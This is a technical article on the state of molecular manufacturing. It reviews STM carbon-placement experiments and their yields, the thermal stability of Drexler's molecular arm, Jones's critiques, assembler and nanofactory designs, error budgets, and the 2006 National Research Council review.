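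In the team's simulation of the transfer, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms as the tool approaches. When the tool withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stands upright on the silicon for a moment, then tips across the trough and bonds to the second bare atom.

In the 2004 simulation, the older germanium tool usually failed to release its carbon. The new tool holds its carbon by one bond instead of two, but calculations still gave little reason to expect success. Cowie and colleagues put the carbon–germanium bond at 5.20 electronvolts and the carbon–silicon bond at 5.14, so on strength alone the carbon–silicon bond, the wrong one, should break slightly more easily. The difference is smaller than the typical error of such calculations, so only an experiment could settle which bond would break.

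The team then used four transfers to build a small structure, placing two carbon pairs side by side and extending each to a chain of four atoms.

| Transfer | Successes | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| One pair extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| The other pair extended to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

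At these rates, all four transfers would succeed about 70 percent of the time, which is enough for small patterns but far too low for a part with millions of atoms. The team separately arranged nine carbon pairs (18 atoms) in an X. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

The chains matter more to Drexler's proposal than the X, because a machine that builds solid objects has to add to its own earlier work, which the atomic pen could not do. To extend a pair of carbon atoms, the operator positions a new tool under the pair. The new carbon bonds to the old, and part of the old pair comes away from the silicon. After the tool withdraws, the four atoms settle into a chain with both ends on the surface.

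The table gives the share of completed reactions that went right, so it leaves out failed releases. If the carbon–silicon bond breaks during withdrawal, the tool takes its carbon back and returns to its original state. The image would then show no change, and the operator would simply try again a little deeper. An unknown number of these failures may have preceded each success. They do no harm in a laboratory that takes an image after every attempt, but a fast machine working without such checks could not be relied on to match these yields.

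### What went wrong

Twenty-four of the 351 completed reactions missed their target. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of bonding at the intended site. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have bent sideways, the operator may have misaimed it, or the hydrogen may have crossed the gap by quantum tunnelling. One reaction probably pulled a silicon atom out of the chip.

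A few failures in the last transfer produced the same wrong carbon structure. Either the tool bonded to the finished chain next to its target, or the new chain bonded to its neighbour before it could settle. Both explanations involve crowding, which would fit that step's lower yield, although 32 attempts are too few to show that the yield really fell. Another 11 reactions left one-off features that the team could not explain. Designers can try to fix a known fault such as a bent tool, but in nearly half of the failures they have no identified fault to correct.

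### Identifying the products

An STM maps electrons and does not identify elements, so the team had to infer what it had made. The evidence for the carbon pair is good. The tool's images changed in a characteristic way after a transfer, and differently when the tool had picked up a hydrogen atom. The new feature sat in the middle of a trough, where known defects of this surface do not occur, and it matched a simulated image.

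The best check came in July 2026, from a different route to the same product. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) put acetylene and ethylene on bare silicon and used electrons from an ordinary metal needle to strip off their hydrogen. Each molecule has two carbon atoms, so both should end up as a bare carbon pair. Both gases gave the same three features. Stronger pulses turned one feature into another but never back into acetylene, as expected if all three were the same stripped molecule in different positions. One of the three was the trough-spanning form that the carbon-placing tool leaves behind.

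The simulated images are weaker support than they appear. MacLean and colleagues chose a computational method that brought the electron energies closer to the experiment, then shifted the energies further. For some structures, including the trough-spanning pair, they showed an electronic state slightly above the lowest one they calculated, because it matched the experimental images better. The agreement between the two gases doesn't depend on any of these choices.

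The four-carbon chain has no independent check of this kind, and no one had reported the structure before. Its identification rests on the tool's images, calculations that put the chain's energy more than 2 electronvolts below that of the alternatives, and a simulated image. The simulated image contains a dark line that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They are probably right about the chain, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pair.

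An assembler would require much more than either structure demonstrates. The team built on silicon, while the published tool designs are for diamond. The largest pattern lay flat on the surface and the longest chain had four atoms, so no one had yet built a solid part. Each tool could deliver only one pair of carbon atoms, whereas the nine-tool set of 2008 depends on reactions that reload the tools. Nothing the team built can move, so all the motion came from a laboratory microscope. The microscope was cooled with liquid helium, and the carbon work did not show what would happen at room temperature.

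### Removing silicon atoms

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much of the control came from preparing the surface. The team used the same carbon-carrying molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and its two carefully placed gaps. The tool left its carbon in 107 of 197 reactions (54 percent), compared with 93 percent on the prepared surface. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of the three positions that the gases had produced. Because the outcomes were so mixed, the team could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five reactions in a row.

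Blue and colleagues redesigned the tool to do the unwanted reaction on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could stand in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 reactions at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and it never left its carbon behind. Even with no failures in 163 reactions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2 percent. The designers had predicted the direction of the change from bond strengths, and the experiment confirmed their prediction. That is encouraging for the larger programme of designing a tool for each reaction, although pulling atoms out of a surface is easier than building on it.

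The score of 100 out of 100 also counts only the type of reaction. Sometimes a single pull dislodged two silicon atoms and left one loose on the surface. The operator could remove the stray atom with another tool, which the team describes as a preliminary form of error correction. The team removed about ten atoms in an L shape this way.

All these inverted-mode results come from one company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents on parts of the work. It treats the data behind the June paper as intellectual property, so outside researchers mostly have to judge the work from the published images and counts.

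In the same experiments, atoms did not always stay where the operator left them. When the team removed one silicon atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes joined into a new pair across the trough, and in one case the surface rearranged itself while the microscope was scanning it. Blue and colleagues expect such movements to matter more as structures grow, and think the same operation may give different results at different temperatures.

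## Keeping a molecular arm steady and clean

In all of these experiments, a laboratory microscope moved the molecules. An assembler would need its own arm, small enough to make about a million movements a second, and Drexler designed one for *Nanosystems*. It is about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, roughly the size of a virus, and has about four million atoms in 49 parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler calculated that, in a vacuum at room temperature, the arm could bring a reactive fragment to the chosen end of a carbon–carbon double bond with about one mistake in a quadrillion attempts.

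In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) explains how the arm would move. Its middle section is a set of tubes that screw into one another. A drive shaft 1.5 nanometres thick turns about 700 times to rotate one tube once, and each rotation moves the tube half a nanometre along its thread. One turn of the shaft therefore changes the arm's length by less than a thousandth of a nanometre. Slanted rotary joints above and below the tubes swing the tip sideways. The controller finds the arm's position by counting turns, so the tip needs no sensor. Fresh tools travel up a channel seven nanometres wide inside the arm.

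Drexler specified the parts as solid shapes with the stiffness of a diamond-like material, without working out where each atom would go. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) finds the mathematics in Drexler's book sound enough to be interesting, but calls the arm "not well understood".

### How far heat moves the tip

An arm behaves like a spring. Pushing its tip sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness, the force needed per unit of displacement. Heat supplies an average energy of ½kT to each direction in which the tip can move. Setting the two equal gives the average value of x², which is the square of the positional uncertainty σ:

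σ² = kT / kₛ

The tip stays within σ of its intended place about two-thirds of the time. A vacuum does not remove the tip's thermal motion, because the heat is in the arm itself. Surrounding gas would not increase it either, since a gas molecule that hits the arm is as likely to remove energy as to add it.

Freitas gives 10 newtons per metre as a typical stiffness for diamond-like parts of this size. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing that by the stiffness gives a σ² of 4.14 × 10⁻²² square metres, so σ is about 0.020 nanometres, less than a seventh of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of the carbon-placing experiments, σ is 0.0024 nanometres.

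The error rate depends on how often large displacements occur, which is rare and very sensitive to stiffness. Moving the tip 0.1 nanometres against a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre takes 0.31 electronvolts, or 12 times kT. Doubling the stiffness doubles that energy, which roughly squares the small probability that heat will supply it.

| Stiffness | σ at 300 K | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off along one axis |
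|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | about 1 in a million |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | about 4 in a trillion |
| 25 N/m (Drexler's arm) | 0.013 nm | about 8 in a quadrillion |

The last row comes close to Drexler's error rate, which he got from a fuller model of a particular reaction. A first machine might need less stiffness. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a minimal assembler that could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, and by this formula a stiffness of about 14 newtons per metre would be enough. Cooling the arm from room temperature to 77 kelvin also helps, reducing the uncertainty as much as nearly quadrupling the stiffness would.

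But 0.1 nanometres is a generous tolerance. The germanium tool's hardest placement allowed an error of only 0.03 nanometres. Drexler's arm would miss by more than that about 2 percent of the time at room temperature, and about four times in a million at 77 kelvin. The error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to one arm doing one reaction with a fairly loose tolerance, and a designer can't assume it for other arms or reactions.

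### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the arm as a single spring fixed to something immovable. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, is one of the few critics to have worked through *Nanosystems*. He objects in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* that the mount would wobble as much as the arm. This had not shown up in simulations of molecular machinery because the software pinned the structures at fixed points. Two springs joined end to end are softer than either alone, so if the base were only as stiff as the arm, the combined stiffness would fall from 25 to 12.5 newtons per metre. The chance of a 0.1-nanometre error would then rise about five-million-fold, to four in a hundred million. The obvious remedy is a much thicker base, which is easier to provide in a fixed factory than in a free-floating assembler.

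The formula also assumes that the arm is at rest. Drexler's arm gives 0.04 nanometres for every billionth of a newton of load. The pull needed to withdraw the germanium tool, about 3.5 billionths of a newton, would stretch the arm by 0.14 nanometres, nearly the length of a bond. The controller could allow for a known stretch, but when the bond broke, the arm would spring back and release about 1.5 electronvolts as vibration, some 60 times kT. An arm this light would vibrate a few thousand times in the microsecond before its next operation, so it could probably settle in time if it had some internal friction. In the 1990s the chemist William Goddard and colleagues proposed simulating a simple assembler, partly to study such disturbances, but Freitas reports that they had apparently not begun by 1998.

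Quantum mechanics adds a small blur in position that cooling can't remove. Freitas estimated it at 0.015 nanometres for a carbon atom held by one bond, but he confused two measures of frequency, which made his estimate about 2.5 times too large. The right figure is nearer 0.006 nanometres. The blur is harmless at room temperature but larger than the thermal motion at 4 kelvin.

Jones accepts Drexler's method and agrees that the uncertainty in the tip's position can be smaller than an atom. He doubts that this is enough for a complicated mechanism, in which every part flexes at once, and asks for simulations that leave both the machine and its mount free to move. Calculation could largely settle this question, but someone would first have to specify a complete machine atom by atom.

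### Surfaces that rearrange

Jones makes a similar complaint about the parts themselves. The software used to draw molecular gears and bearings treats a structure as stable if every atom has its usual number of bonds and none is badly distorted. Real surfaces often break that rule, because atoms at a bare surface lack some of their neighbours and tend to shift and bond to one another in a new pattern, which physicists call reconstruction. The paired atoms on the silicon chips in the carbon-placing experiments are an example, and some small diamond clusters form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. Molecular gears would be particularly vulnerable, since they have a lot of surface for their size and many designs contain strained bonds.

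Drexler's choice of material solves part of this problem. Hydrogen on the outside of a diamond part uses up the spare bonds that drive reconstruction. Moriarty, who led the failed attempt on diamond, concedes in a comment on Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that hydrogen-covered diamond is one of the few surfaces that keep the regular pattern of the crystal beneath and have no unsatisfied bonds. A part also doesn't need to have the most stable arrangement. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but a high energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Jones allows that such parts might be usable, but expects trouble with shapes that aren't simple, compact clusters.

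The hydrogen does not protect the patch where the arm is adding carbon. Atoms can wander on an unprotected patch, as they did in the June 2026 experiments on bare silicon.

Quantum chemistry can show quite convincingly that a part is unstable, but confirming that a part is stable is harder. For a part with thousands of atoms, the surest check is to make it and see whether it keeps its shape.

### Stray molecules

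The reactive tips described earlier would bond to oxygen or water as readily as to the workpiece. Drexler therefore put the machinery in a sealed space where every molecule is known and controlled, which *Nanosystems* calls a eutactic environment. At this scale, a good vacuum requires a chamber with no gas molecules at all. A single gas molecule in a cube 100 nanometres wide exerts a pressure of about 4 pascals, which is a poor vacuum by laboratory standards. At room temperature, that molecule hits the walls several billion times a second until it sticks to something.

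Raw materials have to enter the chamber and products have to leave, and Jones thinks this is where problems will arise. He says the book gives only a rough sketch of its device for admitting selected molecules. Drexler's defenders point to the pumps in cell membranes, but Jones replies that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they can tolerate mistakes. A calcium pump that sometimes passes a sodium ion does the cell little harm. He asks for a rigid valve, designed at the molecular level, that keeps out all oxygen and water.

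That standard is impossible because thermodynamics forbids perfect separation, as Jones himself tells a reader in a comment on the same page. Another reader suggested "6 sigma" reliability, which engineers usually take to mean 3.4 failures per million. That is too lax, because an arm using a million feed molecules a second would meet three or four strays every second.

*Nanosystems* proposes a cascade of receptors, each of which binds the wanted molecule, turns, and releases it on the other side. If each stage let through one wrong molecule for every thousand right ones, and the stages failed independently, five in a row would reduce contamination by a factor of 10¹⁵. Even if half the feed were impurities, an arm working at full speed would then receive about one stray molecule every 30 years. The thermodynamic minimum energy for this is small, about 0.9 electronvolts for each stray molecule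 expelled.

So physics doesn't rule out a clean enough chamber, but the arithmetic depends on a receptor that no one has designed in atomic detail. Calculations could show whether a rigid pocket would select acetylene, for example, over oxygen by a factor of a thousand, but the quality of the seals would have to be tested by experiment. Jones says anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the connections to the outside cause all the problems.

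Even in a sealed chamber, the machine would eventually fail. Freitas, drawing on *Nanosystems*, estimates that several percent of well-designed machines one micrometre across would fail each year, mostly because of background radiation, which is hard to keep out.

### Sticking, friction and heat

As machines shrink, their surfaces grow relative to their volume, and surface forces become harder to overcome. In tiny mechanical devices made from silicon, parts often touch and stick together permanently. Jones warned in 2004 that smaller versions might seize up in the same way. Drexler complained that this ignored a chapter of *Nanosystems* on sliding surfaces, and Jones answered that his warning concerned shrunken silicon devices, not Drexler's designs.

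The chapter argues that smooth, fully bonded diamond surfaces have no spare bonds to grip each other with. If the atoms on the two surfaces don't line up, the forces pushing some atoms forward mostly cancel the forces pushing others back. Freitas adds that such parts would not wear gradually, since the first atom to come loose would count as a breakdown, and that an oil molecule would be a contaminant rather than a lubricant. Jones agrees that clean diamond should slide easily by everyday standards, especially when the atoms don't line up.

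He disputes the book's friction estimates, which he found "much too low" where he could compare them with a simulation published by Harrison and colleagues in 1992. He gives no figure for the gap, but the design's own numbers suggest how large an error it could tolerate. Freitas calculates that the arm would give off 0.1 trillionths of a watt of heat when its tip moves at a centimetre a second. Arms packed solidly together and all moving would give off about a kilowatt per cubic centimetre. According to Rintamaki, *Nanosystems* claims that a coolant could remove about 100 kilowatts from that volume. Friction could then be a hundred times worse than Drexler estimated before the heat exceeded that limit. The heat also falls with the square of the speed, so running the arms ten times slower would make up for a hundredfold error.

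That margin is comfortable if the cooling estimate is right, but the cooling estimate comes from the same book as the friction estimate. Jones is also right that overheating would make the other problems worse. A rearrangement that heat causes once every two hours at room temperature would happen two or three times a second at 400 kelvin. Simulation can improve the estimates of drag between perfect surfaces, but it is much less informative about surfaces with a missing atom or a stray molecule between them. Such defects could make a part stick, and slowing the machine down would not free it. Someone has to build a bearing and run it to find out how those surfaces behave.

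### The motor

*Nanosystems* proposes turning the drive shafts with an electric motor that works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Its rotor picks up charge on one side and releases it on the other. The charge crosses a small gap by tunnelling, because metal contacts would stick together if they touched. Jones objects that the book gives only a broad outline of the motor and does not settle on materials, and that metals are especially likely to have unstable surfaces. He also thinks the motor would need "exquisite precision" despite thermal motion, because the tunnelling current depends so strongly on the width of the gap.

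The last point is weaker than it looks, because thermal fluctuations happen billions of times a second and mostly average out. A typical displacement of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by about 60 percent, but the mean current would be only about 12 percent higher. A gap built 0.1 nanometres too wide would do far more harm, because it would permanently cut the current to a tenth. The choice of materials is the more serious omission in the design, and calculations could begin to address it.

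An arm could also work without the motor. Freitas and Merkle suggest driving it with sound waves sent from outside, which would carry power and instructions. Readers of Jones's page proposed lasers, or a simple electrostatic lever in place of a rotor. A bad motor design would therefore reduce the technology's promised performance but would not make the arm impossible.

### Stiff machines and soft ones

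Jones makes the more general design argument behind these objections in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He says that, unlike a large machine, a very small one in water is affected far more by viscosity than by inertia, is constantly battered by water molecules, and sticks to almost any surface it meets. Living cells use these effects. Random motion carries their components around and brings them together, surface forces assemble them into the right structures, and the cells' motors work by changing shape instead of turning gears. Drexler's machinery has to resist the same effects by being stiff, dry and sealed. Jones calls this working "against the grain" and considers it the approach least likely to deliver results, although he doesn't think it contradicts any physical law.

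Drexler replied in a letter, which Jones reprinted in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. He objected that the article had illustrated his ideas with an artist's picture of a submarine in a blood vessel that was not based on his work, and had left out the analysis of surface forces, friction and thermal motion in *Nanosystems*. He also argued that an artificial machine may differ from its biological counterpart as much as a jet aircraft does from a bird. He added privately that evolution had never explored machines that work without water, so how well cells work is no evidence about such machines.

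That reply is strong, and Jones conceded much of it. He agreed that a design can be optimal only for a particular environment, and he did not rule out stiff machinery working at 3 kelvin in an extreme vacuum. He was more interested in what works in ordinary conditions, mainly because he expected medicine to be an important use. One of his readers answered that Drexler's calculations assume room temperature, and that a machine could be wet on the outside and dry inside. Jones thought that proteins in the body would coat such a machine and clog its valves.

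His general argument is convincing for medical devices but much less convincing for a factory. In a sealed vacuum, the viscosity and the battering disappear. Heat and surface attraction remain, but their effects depend on the stiffness, shape and material of the parts, so they have to be worked out for each design and can't be judged from a general preference for soft machines. Evolution's failure to produce dry machinery is also weak evidence against it, because cells live in water and every intermediate form would have had to survive there.

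Jones's specific objections have held up better. He finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but says that many vital components remain "black boxes". He wrote that if he were asked to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it and award $2 million for preliminary studies. He said that "experiment will decide" his long-term disagreement with Drexler.

In 1995 the Foresight Institute offered $250,000 for something close to the right experiment. According to Freitas, the rules require an arm that fits inside a 100-nanometre cube and can reach any point in a 50-nanometre cube to within 0.1 nanometres, making at least 1,000 movements a second for a minute. The arm does not have to make any chemical bonds. Entrants must also build a tiny calculating device and supply 32 copies of each machine for the judges to test, some until they break.

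## From one arm to a factory

An arm that met the Foresight Institute's specification would still need clean raw material, fresh tools, power, instructions and somewhere to put its waste. It would also be far too slow to make anything large by itself. Designers have usually tried to solve both problems with machines that can make more machines.

### The minimal assembler

*Nanosystems* includes a design for a crude, self-contained assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, in a box about 100 nanometres wide. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the box floats in a solution of feedstock molecules that chemists have already made by ordinary synthesis. Each molecule has a handle of several dozen atoms at one end and, at the other, a chemical group that is stable in the liquid but can be made reactive. A receptor in the wall binds a handle of the right shape and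 rotates to carry the molecule inside. There, two manipulators press molecules together to make the stable group reactive, then apply that group to the workpiece.

The box uses each handle only once. If a 40-atom handle delivered two atoms to the product, the spent handles would contain 20 times as many atoms as the product, and a pump would have to push them all out. Once outside, they could compete with fresh handles for the receptors. Drexler suggested limiting this by altering each handle during use so that receptors no longer bind it, by keeping the spent handles very dilute, or by trapping them in an expandable bag.

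Reloading the tools would avoid most of this waste, but it has to be fast. The germanium tool that Merkle and Freitas analysed takes seven minutes to refill in hot acetylene, so an arm that used a million tools a second would need about 420 million of them refilling at any moment. Together, those tools would weigh thousands of times as much as the arm. A fast machine would have to press new carbon onto its tools mechanically. Freitas and Merkle's nine-tool set includes recharging reactions, but every reload adds steps that can go wrong.

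Drexler's design fills the box with helium so that the pressure inside matches the pressure outside and the walls don't bend. The helium enters through pores that exclude larger molecules. Hydrogen is the contaminant most likely to get through, and patches of reactive surface would remove it.

Power and instructions both arrive as sound. Pressure waves in the liquid squeeze a bellows, which drives several kinds of piston, each with its own pressure threshold. One version has 20 kinds, with thresholds 10 atmospheres apart. A pulse strong enough to move the fifteenth kind also moves the fourteen below it, so the operator has to plan around unwanted movements. The pistons can take 10 million steps a second, but the box completes only about 200 assembly operations a second. At that rate, the box would take a little over a day to build something as complex as itself. Freitas and Merkle point out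 that the design includes no way to detach a finished copy without disturbing the clean space inside the parent.

### Throughput and doubling

To make a kilogram an hour, a factory would have to place 1.4 × 10²² carbon atoms every second. If each arm places a million atoms a second, the factory needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. A plant that made a million arms a second would take 440 years to supply them.

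Doubling is much faster. If each arm and its supporting equipment can make another set, one arm becomes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms after 54 doublings. The kilogram-an-hour factory in *Nanosystems* would weigh about a kilogram, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. At that pace, 54 doublings would take just over two days. Minimal assemblers would be slower. If each performed 200 operations a second, producing a kilogram an hour would take 7 × 10¹⁹ of them, which together would weigh 28 kilograms. Reaching that number would take 66 doublings, or about 11 weeks. These times leave out debugging and assume enough feedstock.

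### Why later designs dropped free-living replicators

In 1986 Drexler warned that a self-copying machine might escape and turn living matter into more of itself, a scenario known as "grey goo" that became the technology's most famous fear. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the announcement of a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explains that such a machine would have to carry complete instructions for building itself, process natural organic matter and move around. The minimal assembler can copy itself, but it could not survive in the wild because it has no stored instructions and depends on specially made feedstock.

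Drexler and Phoenix argued that free-floating replicators were dangerous and also unnecessary, because many simple arms in a factory can share the same equipment. An arm removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The factory itself could not move and would need purified raw materials.

This answers the fear of an accident better than the fear of deliberate misuse. Phoenix said that someone could, with difficulty, build a runaway replicator on purpose, but he was more concerned that factories would produce ordinary, non-replicating weapons in enormous quantities. Rintamaki reports Freitas's argument that runaway replicators would give off enough heat for people to detect and stop them.

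### Phoenix's nanofactory

A year earlier, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) had worked out how a tabletop factory might fit together. The basic unit is a fabricator, a programmable machine about 200 nanometres wide. Each one takes three hours to build a block its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Small cranes then join eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, larger cranes join eight of those cubes, and so on. After 19 rounds the cube is 10.5 centimetres wide and weighs up to four kilograms. Designers call this convergent assembly. The joining adds little time, because all the cranes of one size work at once and the blocks take only a few seconds to travel through the factory.

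The cranes join blocks mechanically, without forming chemical bonds. Phoenix's design covers each face with tiny ridges that interlock with those on the next block. As the faces meet, each ridge splits and spreads, and a sliver of diamond drops into the gap and locks it open. The smallest joints would have about 47 percent of the strength of solid diamond, and somewhat larger ones 68 percent. Drexler had suggested pressing bare diamond faces together until they bonded, but no one had demonstrated a seamless joint of that kind, and stray molecules or radiation damage could hold the faces apart. Heat could still interfere with Phoenix's joints in the last rounds, because a one-degree difference changes the width of the largest face by 126 nanometres. The factory would have to bring the blocks to the same temperature first, or use wider ridges.

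The same liquid carries feedstock in and heat out. Phoenix allowed about 62 electronvolts for each atom placed, although breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes only about 3.6. That adds up to 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so a factory making four kilograms in three hours would give off nearly 200 kilowatts, about as much power as 150 American homes use on average. Ice capsules suspended in the liquid would absorb this heat as they melted, and a flow of less than two litres a second would be enough.

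The factory is easier to control than one might expect from the number of machines. It groups its fabricators into modules of 13,122, with one computer per module, and broadcasts the same product file to every module. The file might be as large as a terabyte. Each computer works out from its position which part of the product to make. It handles errors inside its own module, so it never has to communicate with other modules. Finished products emerge into a balloon of neon or argon, which keeps outside air away from the machinery.

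Phoenix estimated that going from one fabricator to the full factory would take about 60 versions, each roughly twice as large as the last. This would take at least 40 days if every version worked the first time, or five years if each needed a month of debugging. Phoenix expected most versions to need little new engineering, since the factory repeats a few simple layouts. Rintamaki is more doubtful, and treats making the first large object as a separate problem even for someone who already has assemblers.

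The design is useful because it reduces the problem of making large products to making a fabricator, but it doesn't show how to make one. Phoenix wrote that no complete fabricator design existed, and called the three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible". The cranes and cooling channels look like ordinary engineering only if a reliable fabricator can make their parts.

### The error budget

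Drexler argued in 1991 that "little errors can't add up" in molecular manufacturing, because a bond either forms or doesn't. He was right about dimensions, since every correctly bonded diamond block has the same spacing between its atoms, while machined parts can each be slightly too wide until the last one doesn't fit. But the chance that at least one bond is wrong grows with the number of operations. If each operation fails with a small probability p, a product that takes N operations comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN).

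| Error rate per operation | Minimal assembler (20 million atoms) | One of Phoenix's blocks (1.4 billion atoms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million perfect | effectively none |
| 1 in 10 million | 14% perfect | effectively none |
| 1 in 100 million | 82% perfect | 1 in 1.2 million perfect |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.8% perfect | 87% perfect |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.998% perfect | 99.9% perfect |

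The table is based on one operation per atom, which is optimistic because the reaction sequences for Freitas and Merkle's nine tools average five steps each. At five operations per atom and one error per 100 million operations, only 37 percent of minimal assemblers would be perfect.

Laboratory yields are far below these rates. Placing a first carbon pair has a yield of 93 percent. If every step had that yield, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 0.07 percent of the time, or once in 1,400 attempts.

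Still, a population of assemblers could grow without a perfect yield if the parents kept working and faulty copies did no harm. With 82 percent of copies working, minimal assemblers would need about 76 generations to reach a kilogram an hour instead of 66. With 14 percent working, they would need about 360, which would take over a year. At one error in a million, hardly any copy would work and the population would not grow. The first assembler could therefore be about ten times less accurate than Drexler specified, but not a hundred times, unless it could correct its mistakes.

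### Retrying, inspecting and adding spares

The simplest correction is to repeat each operation without checking whether it worked. If an attempt fails 7 percent of the time and each failure leaves the site unchanged, seven independent attempts reduce the failure rate to about one in 100 million. Repetition could suit a reaction such as removing a hydrogen atom, if a second tool does nothing when the hydrogen is already gone. It doesn't help when a failure leaves the wrong structure, as the failures counted in the carbon-placing yields did.

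To correct those failures, the machine would have to inspect and repair its work. If it caught and repaired 99 of every 100 errors, the 100-step sequence would succeed 93 percent of the time. Larger products would need much better inspection. To get from a 7 percent error rate to one in 100 million, the machine could miss only one error in seven million. It would also have to inspect quickly, because an arm making a million movements a second can't stop for a microscope image after each one.

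Building in small pieces greatly reduces the amount of checking. Suppose a product needs 100 steps, each of which succeeds 93 percent of the time. If the maker tests only the finished product, getting a good one takes about 142,000 steps. If the maker instead builds ten pieces of ten steps each, tests them and discards the bad ones, about half the pieces pass and a good product takes about 210 steps. The maker still has to join the pieces reliably, which is one reason Phoenix put so much work into a joint that needs no chemistry.

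Spares make up for machines that break later. Phoenix assumed that radiation would disable one fabricator in 4,000 each year, which means about ten billion failures during every three-hour run. The factory therefore has nine fabricators in each group that needs eight. A group fails only if it loses two, and the chance of that is about two in a million per year. Nine of these groups then form a larger group that again needs only eight, and so on for four levels. The spares add 60 percent to the mass of the fabricators and make radiation very unlikely to stop the factory.

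The same arithmetic shows how much the design depends on accurate chemistry. Phoenix's fabricators can't discard faulty blocks, so one that makes a faulty block keeps it and shuts down permanently. If every misplaced atom spoiled a block, an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ would disable about 0.4 percent of the fabricators in a year of continuous running, and the factory would have roughly a 10 percent chance of failing. At one in 10¹⁴, the factory would probably fail within two months. This is a worst case, because many misplaced atoms would be harmless, but one in 10¹⁵ is the rate Drexler calculated for a single reaction with a loose tolerance. Phoenix acknowledged that a less reliable fabricator would need machinery to detect and discard faulty blocks.

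Spares also don't protect against a design mistake. If a reaction fails whenever the tool reaches the edge of a part, all nine fabricators will fail in the same place.

### The 2006 review

The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) assesses these proposals. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form a structure without outside guidance, was feasible for manufacturing. The committee found that it was for materials and moderately complex devices. It also chose to consider the harder question of systems that build complex products with molecular precision. It expected such systems to need more than self-assembly, because errors accumulate with the number of parts and simple self-assembly cannot correct them.

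The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. It compared them with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with studies of space elevators, and placed them in a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis". It mainly objected that many of the underlying ideas were still undemonstrated. The committee wrote that a computer model can show that a tool would be stable without showing how to build it, so the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

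The committee concluded that no one could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The quality and complexity of their products, and the best path for research, were therefore uncertain too. The committee was pointing to missing evidence and did not say that the machines were impossible.

The committee was too strict when it wrote that making large objects would take "near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency". Phoenix's factory would waste most of its energy and still use less than $20 of electricity per kilogram at 2003 prices. That is too much for cheap bulk materials, but a small expense for computers or medical devices. Error rates matter much more than efficiency, because a factory can pay for extra electricity but can't sell products that don't work.

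The committee also discussed printing, which doesn't depend on self-copying machines. Chipmakers use light to print transistors, and a million modern chips, with 14 billion transistors each, have as many transistors as the kilogram-an-hour factory has arms. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to printing patterns at atomic dimensions. It calculated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest printable feature kept halving every five years, but warned that the trend might not last. Printing flat patterns would not by itself produce a working arm, but it could reduce the number of doublings needed.

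The committee gave general advice on what to do next, without naming a particular experiment. It asked researchers to identify directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, define the most important basic experimental steps, and outline proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. It thought funding should go to investigators who could produce demonstrations linked to the theoretical models.

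Supporters welcomed the review. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called it "quite good" by the standards of earlier Washington reports. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes it as an explicit recommendation to support such experiments as a key milestone. This overstates the committee's endorsement, since the passage the Collaboration quotes only calls experiments "appropriate" for finding out what these systems could do.

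The Collaboration also cites a 2007 call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a response to the review. DARPA wanted researchers to make nanowires, nanotubes or quantum dots with the tips of scanning microscopes, and none of those products requires a molecular arm. By 2026, researchers had measured error rates for a few reactions in inverted-mode STM experiments, but no one had built a molecular assembly system whose speed or efficiency could be measured.

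## Routes from today's tools to a first assembler

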